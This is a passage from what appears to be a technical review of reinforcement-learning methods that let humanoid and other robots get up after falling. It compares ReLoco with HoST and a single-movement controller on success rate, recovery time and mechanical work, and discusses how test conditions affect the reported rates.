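Robots that get up after falling provide a more direct test. A fall violates the constraint of staying upright, but the robot can recover unless the fall damages it. Morimoto and Doya used reinforcement learning to teach a real robot to stand up many years ago, as *ROOF* (2026) recounts, and recent work has extended this to large humanoids. These studies usually report success rates and often report the time to get up. Time matters in robot boxing and football because, as *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) points out, a robot on the ground can neither attack nor defend.

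### Robots that get up after a fall

In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to make a 1.70 m, 64.5 kg humanoid walk, run and get up. The training reward depends on the robot's posture, similar to the methods that have different aims inside and outside the feasible set. The robot earns reward for following speed commands when it is upright and for raising its torso when it has fallen. In both cases, it also earns reward for moving like recorded examples.

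Learning to return is hard because a robot that never gets up collects no experience of success. Fu and colleagues start half of the training runs from postures along a get-up movement. They also pull the simulated robot's head upwards with a force of 400 N, about 60% of its weight, and reduce the force as the robot improves. With this help, the force had dropped to zero after about 1,900 training iterations, whereas without it the success rate took about 16,900 iterations to pass 80%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

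The robot counts as recovered if its torso is upright and more than 1 m high within 5 s and stays that way for another half second. Fu and colleagues compared the policy with HoST, an earlier method for standing up, and with a controller that follows one recorded get-up movement. All three started from the same 1,000 random fallen postures in simulation.

| Method | Recovered | Time (s) | Mechanical work (kJ) |
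|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 98.3% | 2.02 | 3.1 |
| HoST | 99.9% | 1.57 | 10.7 |
| One recorded movement | 49.7% | 2.93 | 1.8 |

HoST is faster and slightly more reliable, but it uses over three times as much mechanical work. The times and work are averages over successful attempts only, so a method that fails on the hardest falls can look better than it is. Counting each failure as 5 s raises the average time for the single recorded movement from 2.9 s to 4.0 s and hardly changes the other two.

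A robot that stays upright for half a second may still be outside its feasible set, since it could topple again a second later. In another, stricter simulated test, Fu and colleagues knocked the robot over while it was moving, gave it 5 s to settle after it got up, and then required it to follow its speed command for 5 s with an average error of at most 0.3 m/s. The policy succeeded in 97.0% of trials. A version trained without the recorded movements followed speed commands more accurately when undisturbed but never got up from a settled fall.

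The real humanoid robot was kicked 47 times while standing. It stayed up five times, and in eight cases the hardware immediately shut down to protect itself. In the other 34, the robot fell and got up again, taking 2.6 s on average over the 30 falls that were timed. The policy therefore succeeded in 34 out of 34 recoveries, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 92% at 95% confidence. For someone who needs the robot to keep working, the shutdowns count as failures too, and the rate is 34 out of 42, or 81%.

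Other robots have had similar results under different criteria. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 trials and took 5 s on average. In most failures, the robot got stuck in a position from which it could not stand up before the trial ended. A crawling robot hand in *Fingers as Legs* (2026) righted itself in 28 of 32 simulated falls, with a median time of 6.1 s. In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), a real robot with wheels on its legs and no arms got up in all 15 outdoor trials.

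The success rates depend heavily on which falls a test includes. Fu and colleagues generated random postures by letting the unpowered robot drop and settle, so it starts at rest and undamaged. They did not measure the force of their kicks or report how hard the robot hit the ground. The force of impact determines how deep the violation is and whether the robot can recover from a real fall.
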